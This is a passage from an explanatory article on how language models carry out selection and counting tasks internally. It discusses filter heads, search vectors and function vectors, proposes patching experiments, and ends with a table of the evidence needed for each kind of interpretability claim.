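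The order of the prompt matters even more. When the question came before the list, replacing the search vectors had almost no effect. The model could check each item as it read it and mark the one that matched. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced one item's hidden states with those from a prompt in which it was the answer, and the other items' hidden states with those from prompts in which they were not. When they also replaced the state at the end of the prompt in an early or middle layer, the model chose the marked item, even though that item matched neither of the two questions involved. The same model therefore has at least two ways of doing the task, so an account of its algorithm has to specify the kind of prompt.

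### What the trace adds to a task vector

Suppose a function vector for "choose the fruit" makes a model pick "plum" from a new list. This shows that a compact signal is enough to start the selection, but not where the model represents each item's meaning, which things it compares, or how the chosen item reaches the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues' account does cover the comparison, and it predicted the surprising result of swapping two keys.

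The two kinds of finding may describe different parts of one process. An inserted function vector might cause later filter heads to form a search vector for "fruit". A researcher could test this by inserting the function vector, comparing the resulting search vectors with those from an ordinary question about fruit, and restoring the filter heads' original search vectors. If the model then stops choosing the fruit, the function vector acted through those heads.

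Sen Sharma and colleagues compared filter heads with function-vector heads. Replacing the search vectors of 79 function-vector heads led to the intended item in only 0.2% of cases. This shows that the two groups have different roles, but function vectors could still matter for selection, because they consist of the heads' outputs and the experiment replaced only the search vectors.

Counting needs a different explanation, because disabling the filter heads lowered accuracy at counting the items in a category by only about ten points. The researchers think the model combines the matches using additional components, which they have not identified. Counting the letters in a word is a different problem, because the model does not receive the letters as separate items. Acharya and colleagues' probes suggest that the word's length becomes available at the answer position, but this does not explain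 how the model calculates it.

The model might retrieve the number of letters in each token and add the numbers. If "pelican" consists of "pel" and "ican", it would calculate 3 + 4 = 7. A researcher could look for the part of the model's state that represents the length of the first token and change it from 3 to 5, leaving the rest unchanged. The answer should become "9" if the model adds the lengths, but stay "7" if it retrieves a stored length for the whole word. This would test a step in the calculation, which inserting a vector for the whole length task cannot do.

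The claims in the following table need different evidence, and a result that supports one of them does not automatically support the others.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The task is decodable | A simple classifier identifies the task on new words and prompts, and does much better than on a control task. |
| The vector is sufficient | Inserting it into prompts without demonstrations produces right answers on new inputs, well above all baselines. |
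| The model needs the component | Disabling it in ordinary few-shot runs lowers accuracy much more than disabling similar components. |
| The vector is specific to the rule | On inputs where rival rules give different answers, the model follows the claimed rule. |
| The representation is general | The result holds for unfamiliar inputs, other list lengths and other prompt formats, and in every model the claim covers. |
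| The algorithm is known | Researchers have identified the intermediate steps, and changing each one in an ordinary run changes the answer as predicted. |
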